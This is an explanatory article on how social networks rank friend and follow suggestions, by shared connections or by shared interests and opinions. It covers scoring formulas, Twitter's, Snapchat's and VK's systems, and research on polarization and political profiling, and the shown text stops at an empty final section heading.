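# Friend and Follow Recommendations on Social Networks: Ranking by Shared Connections or by Shared Opinions, and the Social Effects

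## How friend and follow suggestions work

Social networking services suggest people as well as posts. The suggestions appear as "People You May Know" on Facebook and LinkedIn, "Who to Follow" on X (formerly Twitter), and "Suggested for You" on Instagram. Each one shows an account the user is not yet connected to, next to a button to send a friend request or follow. Researchers call these automated suggestions link recommendations, because accepting one adds a link to the network.

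Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* presents People You May Know as a way to find people a user might want to add as friends. According to Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, Instagram bases its suggestions on the user's interests and the content and accounts they already engage with. X's *Account Recommendations* says its system helps people who are unfamiliar with the platform find accounts quickly. Helping newcomers also matters commercially, because people who join and find nothing of interest are unlikely to come back. In *WTF*, their 2013 account of the system they built at Twitter, Gupta, Goel and colleagues recall that people inside and outside the company saw the lack of suggestions as a critical gap. Three engineers began work in spring 2010, and the feature went live that summer.

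*The Who-To-Follow System at Twitter*, written by company staff when the service had some 240 million active users, credits Twitter's follow suggestions directly with more than one-eighth of all new connections. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, mention a share above 50% for LinkedIn, citing a page by its engineering team. Both numbers come from the companies, and a count of accepted suggestions includes some pairs who would have connected anyway.

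*Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data* (Malik and Pfeffer, 2016) gives an outside estimate of how many friendships People You May Know added on Facebook. It uses dated friendships from Facebook's New Orleans network, which cover the feature's launch on 26 March 2008. Malik and Pfeffer fitted one curve to the daily number of new friendships before the launch and another to the number after it, then measured the jump between the two at that date. Before the launch, users formed an average of 314 friendships a day. The estimated jump was 319 a day with smoothing over a short span of days and 201 with a long one, an increase of 64% to 102%. The method assumes that nothing else changed that day, and a jump at launch is a poor guide to the feature's contribution years later. Part of the jump was probably a backlog, since an earlier analysis of the same data, which Malik and Pfeffer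 summarise, found that 60% of the extra links joined users who could have befriended each other more than six months before.

### Users and links

Researchers treat a social network as a set of users and the links between them. On Facebook and LinkedIn, both people must agree to a link, so it has no direction. On Twitter, a user can follow someone who never follows back, and posts then travel one way. By August 2012, Twitter's active users had more than 20 billion follows. Gupta and colleagues prefer to call Twitter's network an "interest graph" because most follows express interest in a subject and only some reflect family or friendship.

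The direction of links affects what counts as a good suggestion. A sports fan may want to follow the broadcaster ESPN without resembling it, but two fans who follow the same accounts resemble each other and might also enjoy following each other. Most academic work on user recommendation ignores direction, as the Twitter engineers point out, and this limits how well its results apply to services built on one-way follows.

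Friend and follow links matter for opinion because they help determine whose posts a person reads. The same system can also suggest both accounts and posts. In the code that X has published, the service that recommends accounts to follow also supplies posts from those accounts to the main feed.

### Gathering, ranking and filtering

A service with hundreds of millions of users cannot score every pair of unconnected people, so it first gathers a manageable pool of candidates for each user. It then scores and ranks the candidates and removes people who should not appear.

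Friends of friends are the obvious candidates to suggest. Twitter told users in 2010 that the first version of its suggestions drew on the people they followed and the people those people followed. This pool can be huge because some accounts follow enormous numbers of others, so engineers rely on shortcuts and samples. They also combine methods: by 2013 Twitter's standard version blended the results of about 20 algorithms, and over the next decade the company built dozens of candidate sources, most of which used only a small part of what it knew about a user. Twitter's *Model-based candidate generation for account recommendations* describes a gathering step that leaves hundreds to thousands of candidates. Anyone this step misses cannot appear in the final list, however highly the ranking model would have scored them.

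In the ranking step, a machine-learning model scores and sorts the remaining candidates, and the user sees between one and a few tens of names. Filtering removes accounts that the user already follows or has dismissed. In the 2010 version, clicking "hide" told the system to try not to show that person again. Filters can run at several points, including before the scoring.

The score is usually an estimate of the probability that the user will accept the suggestion. Gupta and colleagues describe ranking as a yes-or-no prediction of whether a link between the two accounts would form, and the later Twitter system learned from users' actual follows. Engineers then check the predictions against behaviour. Their simplest measure is the follow-through rate, the number of follows a set of suggestions produces divided by the number of times the suggestions were shown. If 1,000 showings lead to 20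 follows, the rate is 2%.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that new users accept more suggestions than experienced ones regardless of quality, and that this measure counts a follow the user never acts on as much as a valuable one. They therefore also tracked how much users engaged with the accounts they had accepted. Neither measure shows how the new links affect the network as a whole, such as whether they connect separate circles of people or add links within existing ones. Any such effect is a by-product of predicting acceptance and depends on which facts about two people make acceptance likely.

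### Why a shared contact or a shared trait predicts a link

Two people who have a friend in common are more likely to become connected than two people who have none. Sociologists call this tendency triadic closure, since the new link completes a triangle. It may happen because the common friend introduces them or vouches for them, because they keep meeting at that friend's house, or because all three met through the same hobby.

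Mosleh, Eckles and Rand isolated the effect of a visible mutual contact in a field experiment on X, described in MIT Sloan's *The invisible handshake* (2025). They created bot accounts that looked human, had them follow ordinary users, and noted who followed back. From the followers of those who did, they chose users with no other connection to the bots and had a bot follow each one. In one group, the bot was still connected to the person in the middle, so its profile showed a mutual contact. In the comparison group, the researchers had already removed that connection by briefly blocking and unblocking. The visible mutual contact raised the rate of following back by 35%.

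So people do respond to a shared contact in itself, but the effect is much smaller than the closure observed in existing networks. The researchers suggest that shared interests and similar circumstances account for some of the difference. A shared contact also provides information about what two people have in common, which a recommender can use without any data on their tastes. It needs only the network, where it measures what is called structural similarity, usually by counting shared connections.

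Recommenders also strengthen the pattern they draw on. Before People You May Know launched, each new friendship in the New Orleans data completed about six triangles on average. Malik and Pfeffer estimate that the launch raised this figure by 3.85, or 63%.

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be linked, whether they are similar in age, occupation, home town, taste or political view. This tendency makes links easier to predict. It arises partly because people like the company of those who resemble them and partly because similar people turn up in the same places. Many friendships between like-minded colleagues can therefore form without any preference for like-minded friends, because the workplace recruits a certain kind of person. Studies that model behaviour often call the preference alone choice homophily.

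A recommender that uses homophily can compare users by their opinions or their interests, which are easy to confuse. Opinion similarity measures how close two users' views on an issue are. Interest similarity is based on the topics they follow and the content they engage with. Two people who follow the same basketball players may vote for opposing parties, while two people who follow the same campaign groups probably do not. Most theoretical work is about opinions, while the platforms talk about interests.

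In practice, shared connections and shared opinions overlap. If people tend to befriend those who agree with them, a friend's friend probably agrees with them too, so a recommender that ignores opinion data will still suggest many like-minded people. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* that friends also influence each other's views. Closure (befriending friends of friends), homophily (befriending people who are similar) and influence all lead to dense groups of people who agree, so it is hard to tell from a snapshot of such a group which of the three processes produced it.

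### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

In public debate, people tend to use "polarization" for almost any division that social media might cause. Studies of link recommendation measure at least four different things, and a recommender can make one of them worse without changing the others.

Dantas Franco and colleagues define polarization narrowly, as the standard deviation of opinions in a population, which is zero only when everyone holds the same view. Radicalization is the average distance of opinions from neutral, regardless of side. Fragmentation is the splitting of the network into parts with no path of links between them, and researchers measure it by counting the parts. Segregation means that groups have fewer links between them than chance mixing would produce. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, measure it by subtracting a community's share of the population from the share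 of the community's links that stay inside it.

In an example network of eight users, friendships and opinions are both unrelated to where people live. Ana, Ben, Caro, Dan, Eva, Finn, Gita and Hugo form a line, and each is friends only with the people next to them, which makes seven friendships. Ana, Dan, Eva and Hugo live in the north of a city and the other four in the south. Of the 28 possible pairs, 16 consist of a northerner and a southerner, so if friendships formed by chance, four of the seven would be expected to cross the city, and four do. The city is debating a new stadium, and opinions run from −3 (firmly against) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (firmly in favour). Four people are at −1 and four at +1, with two of each in each half of the city.

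Now make one change at a time, always starting again from this position.

| Change | Polarization | Radicalization | Friendships across the city (chance: 4) | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The four opponents move to +1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Everyone moves two points towards support | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| The line re-forms with all northerners at one end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
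| Dan drops Eva and befriends Ana | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the second row, the disagreement vanishes although nobody's view is milder than before. In the third, people are as far apart as at the start, but half of them are now firm supporters and nobody is against. The fourth row separates northerners from southerners almost completely, yet a rumour could still pass from one end of the line to the other. The last row needs only one swap of friends, after which Ana, Ben, Caro and Dan form a closed ring and the other four form a separate line. Nothing can pass between the two groups, even though each still mixes northerners and southerners.

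The outcomes are separate in the example because it defines groups by address. If a study instead defines groups by opinion, such as supporters and opponents, people who change their minds also change groups, so segregation can rise or fall without anyone gaining or losing a friend. Influence also links the outcomes. If people drift towards their friends' views, the two halves of the network in the last row may end up with different opinions, because people in one half don't hear from people in the other. The popular term "echo chamber" usually means a densely linked neighbourhood of like-minded users, but some authors require only the density or only the like-mindedness.

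### Whom people know or what they think

Matching people by whom they know is likely to affect society differently from matching them by what they think, because strict matching by opinion rarely introduces people who disagree. Matching by shared connections can do so when a user's friend has friends with different views, and the shared friend gives both people a reason to accept the suggestion.

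The opposing argument is that the two signals overlap. Where friendships already follow lines of opinion, friends of friends are like-minded too, so both methods produce much the same list. Matching by connections also keeps people inside circles they already belong to. Mosleh, the experiment's co-author, says that closure in general often yields redundant contacts in place of ties to new communities.

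There is evidence that such redundancy makes a network less useful for finding work. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* describes an experiment in which LinkedIn randomly varied how many close and distant contacts it suggested to users, measuring closeness by the proportion of mutual connections. According to UTS (2022), the experiment covered more than 20 million users, and the people most likely to help someone into a new job were acquaintances with about ten contacts in common. Ranking suggestions only by the number of shared contacts would place closer friends above these acquaintances.

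That study concerns jobs and compares close contacts with distant ones, so it is not enough to determine how recommending people by shared connections or by shared opinions affects users' opinions. Those effects depend on how sorted the network already is, how strongly the recommender favours the most similar candidates, and whether people's views move towards those of their new contacts.

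## Ranking by shared connections

A recommender that ranks people by structural similarity scores each candidate using the links between people. Researchers have proposed many scoring formulas, and four appear often in the literature. These four differ mainly in how they treat people with very many contacts.

### Four scores

In the formulas, N(x) is the set of x's contacts and d(x) is the number of people in that set.

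The common-neighbour count is the number of contacts that two people share:

CN(x, y) = |N(x) ∩ N(y)|

Counting shared connections is the most direct way to apply triadic closure. But someone with thousands of contacts will share a few of them with many people, and the count does not adjust for this.

The Jaccard index divides the count by the number of people who are a contact of x, of y or of both:

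J(x, y) = |N(x) ∩ N(y)| / |N(x) ∪ N(y)|

The Jaccard index runs from 0, when two people have no contacts in common, to 1, when their contacts are identical. It is the probability that a name picked at random from their combined contact lists is on both. Three shared contacts therefore raise the index a lot for two people with five contacts each, but very little for two people with 500 each.

Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar devised their score in 2003 to decide whether two personal home pages were related. They gave more weight to features that few pages had. In a social network the shared features are shared contacts, and the score becomes:

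AA(x, y) = Σ 1 / log d(z), added up over every shared contact z

Two people who both know someone with ten contacts probably belong to the same circle, while two people who both know a celebrity may have nothing else in common. Because of the logarithm, a shared contact's weight falls slowly as their number of links grows, so one with 1,000 links counts a third as much as one with ten.

Personalised PageRank uses a random walk. A walker starts at x and keeps moving to a randomly chosen contact of whoever they have reached, except that at every step there is a fixed probability α of jumping back to x. The score of a candidate y is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

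p(y) = (1 − α) × Σ p(z) / d(z), added up over every contact z of y

Each person's score flows in equal parts to their contacts, and the starting person x receives an extra α. The method adapts PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages and in which the jumps can land anywhere on the web. Unlike the other three scores, it counts routes of every length, so someone three steps away can still score. The jumps back to x keep the result local. Without them, the time the walk spends at each person would depend only on how many contacts that person has, and every user would get the same list.

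### A worked example

In a new example, a user, Ana, has three contacts, B, C and D. B and C have 10 contacts each, and D has 1,000. The recommender is comparing two candidates, E and F. E has three contacts, including B and C. F has 100 contacts, including B, C and D.

| Score | E | F | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 2 | 3 | F |
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.03 | E |
| Adamic–Adar | 0.87 | 1.01 | F |
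| Chance that a two-step walk from Ana ends there | 6.67% | 6.70% | F, barely |

For the Jaccard index, Ana's and E's lists together hold four different people, two of whom are on both. Ana's and F's lists together hold 100 people, because F knows everyone Ana knows, and three are on both. For Adamic–Adar with natural logarithms, B and C contribute 0.43 each and D contributes 0.14. The last row covers only the first two steps of a personalised PageRank walk. The walker picks B, C or D with equal probability and then one of that person's contacts, so the route through D adds almost nothing to F's score. Longer walks would usually raise F's score, since F's 100 contacts give the walker many more ways to reach F.

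D is a popular shared contact, and Adamic–Adar and the random walk both discount D, the walk far more heavily. F is a popular candidate, and only the Jaccard index lowers F's score for being popular. F shares with Ana everyone that E shares with her, plus D, so any score that only adds a positive amount for each shared contact ranks F above E, however heavily it discounts D. The Jaccard index ranks F below E whenever F has more than six contacts.

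A service that uses the common-neighbour count or Adamic–Adar will therefore tend to suggest well-connected people. That may suit a service where people follow broadcasters and politicians, but it is less clearly right where they want to find old classmates. The Jaccard index has the opposite fault of favouring people with few connections. A newcomer whose only contact is B would score 0.33 with Ana, more than ten times F's score, because of one shared contact.

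Academic simulations often use one of these formulas in place of a real platform's system. For example, *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jaccard index to imitate "people you may know" suggestions. It also uses a version of PageRank whose random walk is more likely to move to like-minded contacts.

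### Early tests of accuracy

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004) made the classic comparison of such scores in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*. From an online archive, they built co-authorship networks for five areas of physics, using dated papers to show who had worked with whom and when. They used each method to predict, from the collaborations of 1994–96, which pairs of scientists would write together for the first time in 1997–99. The test covered only people with at least three papers in each period. For each method, they took as many top predictions as there were new pairs (1,150 in condensed-matter physics) and counted how many were right.

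Guessing at random in that field would have found about two of the new pairs. The common-neighbour count found 69, personalised PageRank 69, the Jaccard index 71 and Adamic–Adar 92. The ranking of the methods changed from field to field. In astrophysics no method beat the common-neighbour count, while in general relativity personalised PageRank did better than Adamic–Adar at some settings of α. Over all five networks, the best result came from a variant of the Katz score, which adds up all the paths between two people and gives short ones more weight. It was right about 16% of the time.

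Researchers who shared a co-author were much more likely to start working together. In condensed-matter physics, 5,145 pairs had a co-author in common but had not worked together, and 190 of them later did. That is about 1 in 27, compared with 1 in 680 for pairs in general. But those 190 pairs made up only a sixth of the new collaborations. Across the five fields, between 71% and 83% of new collaborations were between people with no co-author in common, which a method that counts shared contacts can't predict.

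The advantage over chance also depended on how broad the network was. The common-neighbour count beat random guessing by a factor of 6 among authors at two theoretical computer science conferences and by a factor of 147 in a database covering many subjects. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg attribute the difference to random guesses in a broad network mostly pairing people from different fields. Much of the predictive value of shared contacts therefore comes from identifying a person's field or circle. They are much less useful for predicting who will choose whom within a small circle, where anyone might work with anyone.

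These tests don't match a platform's situation, because scientists choose collaborators from everyone they might meet, not from a list of suggestions. Most platforms' own tests therefore use suggestions that users have seen.

### Twitter's 2013 design

Twitter's first recommender, which Gupta and colleagues describe, extended the random walk to hundreds of millions of users. Its engineers made the unusual choice of keeping the whole network in the memory of a single server. At about five bytes per follow, 20 billion follows take up some 100 gigabytes, and the company was buying servers with 144 gigabytes of memory. If the engineers had split the network across machines, walks would constantly have had to cross from one machine to another, because an account such as Barack Obama's, with 28 million followers, has links to every part of the network.

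The server simulated walks from the user and counted the visits to each account instead of solving the PageRank equation. This required memory only for the accounts the walks reached. Twitter's engineers called the most-visited accounts the user's "circle of trust" and kept about 500 of them.

The next stage arranged accounts in two columns, with the circle of trust on the left and everyone those accounts follow on the right. A second random walk moved between the columns two links at a time, from an account on the right to one of its followers in the circle, then to another account that this follower follows. The engineers adapted this procedure from SALSA, an algorithm for ranking web search results. Twitter suggested the accounts on the right that the walk visited often. The scores on the left showed which members of the circle most resembled the user, and Twitter could suggest those too.

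Two columns suit a network of one-way follows because they separate accounts a user may want to read from accounts that resemble the user. Gupta and colleagues report that the method worked well in production, but they are not certain why. Their best explanation is that it matches the circularity of the problem, in which people follow accounts that similar people follow, and people are similar if they follow the same accounts.

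Each server could produce about 100 suggestions for a user in less than half a second on one processing thread. But memory was so limited that the random walks could use little except the follow links. Twitter was already replacing the design in 2013. In the new version, the random walks only proposed candidates, and a statistical model then rescored them using profile information and a network that also recorded retweets, mentions and replies between users.

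### Learned positions in the network

Later systems learn an embedding for each user from the network. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a hundred or so, that places the user at a point in an abstract space. Training arranges the points so that people who are close in the network are close in the space. Node2vec, a widely used method, does this by taking many short random walks through the network and moving the points of people who appear on the same walks closer together. The recommender can then score any pair of users by how close their points are, without listing their shared contacts.

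Graph neural networks replace a fixed rule like Adamic–Adar's logarithm with one fitted to the data. Each user starts with a list of numbers, and the network blends it with the lists of the user's contacts. Doing this twice also brings in the contacts' contacts. The model learns how to blend the lists from past behaviour, such as which suggestions people accepted, and it can learn to give some contacts more weight than others.

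*GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the change at Snapchat. The company used to find candidates mainly by searching through friends of friends. It then trained a graph neural network on friendships between recently active users and suggested the people whose points were nearest to the user's own. In live tests, this raised a set of company measures, including new friendships made, by 7% to 11.6%. The engineers then limited the data, without changing the model, to links between people who had recently interacted, because old friendships are a poorer guide to a person's current circle. This brought a further gain of 5.8% to 10.8% and made the friendship network smaller, so it took less computing to process.

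*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes a system at VK, a Russian social network with 194 million active users and 28 billion links. Tens of millions of people can be within two links of a single user, so the model samples 30 contacts at each step. It also ignores any friendship formed after the suggestion it is learning from. When the engineers removed this safeguard, accuracy fell because the model had learned from links that would not yet exist in real use.

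Accuracy here is the probability that the model ranks a suggestion the user accepted above one the user did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. VK's previous system scored 0.557 and the new one scored 0.628. The model reached 0.524 with only a user's age, gender and number of friends, and 0.600 with only the learned positions, so a person's place in the network was much more informative than the few profile facts VK used. These scores look low partly because the test covers only people whom an earlier step had already picked as plausible, which makes them harder to tell apart.

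In a two-week live test, users who saw the new ranking added 16.0% more friends from suggestions than users who saw the old one, and 11.5% more people added at least one. Time spent reading the feed rose by 0.28%. Some of these friendships might have formed without the suggestions. VK still uses Adamic–Adar, a formula from 2003, as one of its methods for gathering the candidates that the neural network ranks.

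Shared contacts are a weaker guide in online games, since players often want teammates of similar ability. *FROG* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese games company Tencent, describes a model that uses the number of common friends as one of many inputs, along with game level, profile pictures, nicknames and how often two people have played together. On records of past friend requests, the model's hit rate was up to 15.8% higher than that of the next-best method.

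### Where the signal fails

A new user with no links shares no connections with anyone. The common-neighbour count, the Jaccard index and Adamic–Adar are then zero for every candidate, and a random walk cannot leave the user's account. Someone who joins VK after the latest round of training has no learned position either, so the model relies on little more than profile facts, which on their own did only slightly better than guessing. Twitter refreshed its copy of the network once a day, so its engineers built separate real-time methods for newcomers. For example, as soon as a new user had followed two accounts, the system could start its walk from the user's account and the two followed accounts. Snapchat's engineers add weaker links for people who have too few strong ones.

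The tilt towards well-connected people persists even when the method discounts popular go-betweens. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, proved a result about the simplest friend-of-friend recommender, which takes two random steps from a user along follow links and suggests whoever it reaches. In a network wired at random, apart from each account's fixed number of followers and follows, the probability of suggesting account j to any other user is approximately:

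number of j's followers / total number of follows in the network

The second step in effect picks a follow at random, so it is more likely to lead to an account with many followers. An account with a million followers will appear 1,000 times as often as one with 1,000. The proof leaves out the communities found in real networks, but Su and colleagues also found that the most popular accounts gained most after Twitter introduced its suggestions.

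Whether users want suggestions of well-connected people depends on the service. At VK, where friendship is mutual, ranking candidates only by their number of friends scored 0.505, almost the same as guessing. So if a friendship service favours well-connected people, its ranking formula is a likelier cause than its users' preferences.

Scores based on shared contacts also miss everyone more than two steps away, as the co-authorship tests showed. Looking further out doesn't easily fix this, because almost everybody is within a few steps. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg give the example of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who is three co-authorships away from the mathematician Paul Erdős, as close as most mathematicians are.

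Snapchat's engineers ran into a similar problem with learned positions. Searching for the people nearest to a user limited the variety of suggestions and missed relevant ones. Searching from the positions of the user's friends instead widened the search, though it still started from people the user already knows. With this change, two of the company's measures rose by 10.2% and 13.9%, and Snapchat made the new method standard.

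In the bachelor's thesis *Polarisation and Influence in Online Social Networks*, Mihaila (2026) points out that suggestions based on node2vec may preserve or deepen the separation between tightly knit groups, because its random walks follow existing links and so mostly stay inside them.

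## Ranking by shared interests and opinions

Unlike scores based on links, a recommender that compares what people like or think can help users who have no contacts and match people who are far apart in the network. Two strangers with no contact in common can still share a hobby or a political view. But a service already stores every link, while it has to infer users' tastes and views from what they do.

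### Scoring the distance between opinions

Academic models avoid this difficulty by giving each simulated user an opinion in the form of a number, like the positions from −3 to +3 in the stadium example. The recommender then favours candidates whose numbers are close to the user's own. Dantas Franco and colleagues turn the distance between two opinions into the probability that user i receives user j as a suggestion:

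H(i, j) = [ |x(i) − x(j)| × (1 − 2ε) + ε ]^(−β) / Σ [ |x(i) − x(k)| × (1 − 2ε) + ε ]^(−β), added up over every user k who is not yet i's friend

Here x(i) is user i's opinion and β is the similarity strength. Because the exponent is negative, a smaller gap between two users' opinions gives a higher score. The small constant ε adds some randomness and keeps the score finite when two users hold exactly the same opinion.

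Take a user at +1 and three candidates, at +1.2, +2 and −1. With ε small enough to ignore, the chances of each being the suggestion are:

| Similarity strength β | Candidate at +1.2 | Candidate at +2 | Candidate at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

At β = 0, opinions make no difference. At β = 2, the opponent almost never appears among the suggestions, and even a supporter with somewhat stronger views rarely does.

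This score takes no account of the network, so the candidate at +1.2 could be anyone on the service. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues combine opinions with links by changing the steps of personalised PageRank. Opinions in their model run from −1 to +1, and the chance of a step from u to a contact v depends on how close the two are:

w(u, v) = 1 − |o(u) − o(v)| / 2

P(u → v) = w(u, v) / Σ w(u, z), added up over every contact z of u

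Suppose Ana's opinion is +0.8 and her three contacts are at +0.6, 0 and −0.8. The weights of her links to them are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. An ordinary random walk would step to each contact a third of the time, but the weighted walk steps to them 53%, 35% and 12% of the time. If two connected people hold opinions of −1 and +1, their link has a weight of zero and the walk never uses it.

Each weight compares the two people joined by a link, not the starting user and the final candidate. The walk rarely steps directly from Ana to her opponent, but it can still reach other opponents through the moderate contact, in two steps that are each more likely. The method therefore matches people by opinion less strictly than a score based directly on the distance between their opinions.

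### Scoring interests

An opinion on a single issue has two sides, and a user is nearer to one or the other. Interests are a mixture of topics with no sides. A simple way to compare them is to sort each user's posts by topic, record the share of posts on each topic, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = Σ a(t) × b(t) / ( √Σ a(t)² × √Σ b(t)² ), added up over every topic t

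The score is 1 when two users have the same mixture of topics and 0 when they have no topic in common. If one user posts about football 80% of the time and politics 20%, and another posts about football 60% of the time and politics 40%, their score is 0.94. They may still support opposing parties, because the score measures how much they post about politics, not their political opinions.

Large services mostly learn likeness from behaviour instead of fixing a formula in advance. The model that Twitter described in 2022 is a well-documented example. It consists of two neural networks, which engineers call towers. One takes what Twitter knows about a user as a reader and produces an embedding of the user's habits of consumption. The other takes what Twitter knows about an account as a source of posts, including the general character of its audience, and produces an embedding of what it offers.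 The model then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

s(c, p) = Σ u(c, k) × v(p, k), added up over every position k in the lists

estimated probability that c follows p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In a simplified example where each list has only two numbers, a reader at (1, −0.5) and an account at (0.8, −1.2) have s = 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. For the same reader and an account at (−1, 2), s is −2 and the probability is 12%. Twitter trained the model on real follows, adjusting both towers so that pairs joined by a follow scored high. To suggest accounts to a user, the system calculates that user's embedding and looks up the accounts nearest to it.

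A two-tower model suits one-way follows because a reader's habits can match what an account posts even when the reader and the account have little else in common. It also let Twitter feed many kinds of information into one model. The company says the model raised engagement in live tests and helped new users follow more accounts, but it gave no figures.

The model in this design learns whatever helps to predict follows. If people tend to follow politicians they agree with, the embeddings will separate left from right, even though the design doesn't use people's stated beliefs and nobody has labelled either side.

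### When interests give away opinions

Academic models use people's opinions in place of the interests that platforms describe. This is reasonable only where people's interests correlate with their opinions, and the strength of that correlation varies widely.

On Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion forums, people's interests and political opinions are closely linked. According to *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022), a user's activity in non-political forums alone can predict their political ideology very accurately. One explanation is that the same psychology influences both a person's hobbies and their politics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, describe a similar link between politics and slang or taste in music. Because people's traits come in clusters, following a particular band can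 indicate a person's political leaning.

Matching people by a shared interest does not always match them by politics. *Rooting for the same team* (Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna, 2023) found that supporters of most big Brazilian football clubs were not strongly aligned with one political side, and that the clubs' supporters were demographically similar. A recommender that matched Brazilians by club would therefore introduce many people to their political opponents. Matching them by an interest more closely tied to politics would introduce fewer, although a platform could truthfully describe both methods as matching by interest.

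### What the follow network reveals

Researchers have inferred political positions from online links for over a decade. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023) lists reconstructions of social network users' positions along one, two, or a variable number of political dimensions. As in triadic closure, the inference relies on shared connections. People who follow the same politicians probably have similar politics, and someone who follows several left-wing members of parliament and no right-wing ones is probably on the left. Repeatedly retweeting someone also suggests agreement with them.

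Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, looked for the same information in "Who to Follow" suggestions. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France used a browser plug-in that recorded more than 2.5 million suggestions. X's engineers have published the general design of an embedding that feeds the system, which gives every account a position made of 256 numbers. It scores a possible link of type r, such as a follow, from account s to account t as follows:

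f(s, r, t) = (φ(s) + φ(r)) · φ(t)

Here φ(s) and φ(t) are the positions of the two accounts, φ(r) is a shift that the system learns for each type of link, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, as in the two-tower model. X has not published the positions, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched for positions that gave high scores to the suggestions and follows in their data and low scores to a sample of pairs absent from it.

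On data not used for fitting, ranking by the reconstructed positions placed accounts that X had suggested above accounts it had not suggested 70% of the time. Ranking friends of friends by the number of shared contacts did so 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For 8,249 of the accounts, the researchers also had estimates of left–right position, based on which members of parliament the users followed and calibrated with political surveys. They searched the 256-dimensional space for the direction that best matched those estimates and found one with a correlation of 0.887, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best directions for age and gender had correlations of 0.562 and 0.384.

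The map also had a clear direction for interest in news, with a correlation of 0.848, separate from the left–right direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used this separation to test what would happen if a recommender lost its political information. They removed the left–right direction, then repeatedly removed any remaining trace of it until nothing significant was left. They calculated 50 suggestions per user from the original map and 50 from the altered one. The accounts suggested from the altered map were more politically varied, by about half a standard deviation, but the topics they posted about stayed nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.948. So in this map, much of the political similarity between users and their suggested accounts was not a side effect of shared topics. No user saw the altered suggestions, so the test cannot show whether people would have accepted them.

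The correlation of 0.887 is weaker evidence about X than it appears. The map is a reconstruction based on 4.4 million follows as well as 110,000 distinct suggestion pairs. The left–right estimates also come from follows, so some agreement between them and the map is expected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reply that if part of X's data is enough to learn users' politics, the full system must be able to learn them too. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti, 2026) supports that reply with a partly simulated experiment in which recommenders formed a map of users' ideology from the minimal data that any platform has.

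Under European data protection law, processing data that reveals a person's political opinions requires that person's explicit consent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that a recommender might break this rule without its operator intending or knowing it.

### Why shared contacts reveal shared politics

Shared connections can indicate shared opinions even without an embedding. Suppose a large network has two political camps of equal size, and 80% of each person's friends belong to that person's own camp. If two people are both friends of Zoe, the chance that both belong to her camp is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the chance that both belong to the other camp is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. They therefore belong to the same camp 68% of the time.

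Call that figure a. If friendships depend on nothing except camp, the chance that two people with k shared contacts agree is:

a^k / ( a^k + (1 − a)^k )

Two people with two shared contacts have an 82% chance of agreeing politically, and with three the chance is 91%. A friendship, which carries an 80% chance, is a stronger sign of agreement than one shared contact but a weaker one than three. A service that ranks candidates by the number of shared contacts would thus suggest people who are more politically uniform than the user's existing friends, even if it held no data on politics. If friendships had no connection with politics, friends would have a 50% chance of agreeing, and no number of shared contacts would be evidence of agreement.

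Real friendships depend on much more than politics, which weakens the inference from shared contacts to shared opinions. Three shared contacts may all come from one office, which makes them little better evidence of a person's views than one contact would be. How well shared contacts indicate shared opinions therefore depends on whether homophily or triadic closure produced the clusters in the network. The two can also reinforce each other. In the model in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2018), triadic closure could greatly amplify even a small preference for similar people.

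*Disentangling homophily, community structure and triadic closure in networks* (Peixoto, 2021) presents a method for separating homophily from triadic closure using a single snapshot of a network. The method assumes that links first form according to the groups people belong to, and that further links then form between people who share a contact, closing triangles. An algorithm estimates the probability that each link came from the first stage or from closure. It selects the explanation that describes the network with the least information, so it adds groups or closure only when they explain enough links to justify the added complexity.

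Peixoto first tried the method on an artificial network of 100 people who had linked at random and then closed triangles. A standard method for finding groups reported five communities, none of them real. The new method correctly reported a single group. It then gave quite different answers for different real networks:

| Network | Groups found by the standard method | Groups found when closure is allowed for |
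|---|---|---|
| Students cooperating on homework | 9 | 1 |
| Friendships among high-school students | 26 | 9 |
| Co-authorships in network science | 27 | 3 |
| Games between American college football teams | 11 | 11 |

Among the homework partners, the apparent groups came entirely from people choosing to work with their partners' partners. At the high school, real groups remained and mostly matched the students' year, but one tight cluster of younger students consisted of a single student's friends, who had later befriended each other. The football network also has many triangles, but the conferences explain all of them, because teams play most of their games within their own conference.

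In a network like the football one, shared contacts are a good guide to what two people have in common. In one like the homework network, they mainly reflect who introduced whom, so matching people by shared contacts would not match them by any trait. The method's results depend on its assumptions about how networks grow. Because it finds groups from links alone, without data on opinions, it cannot show whether a group's members share an opinion.

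### What makes people accept a tie

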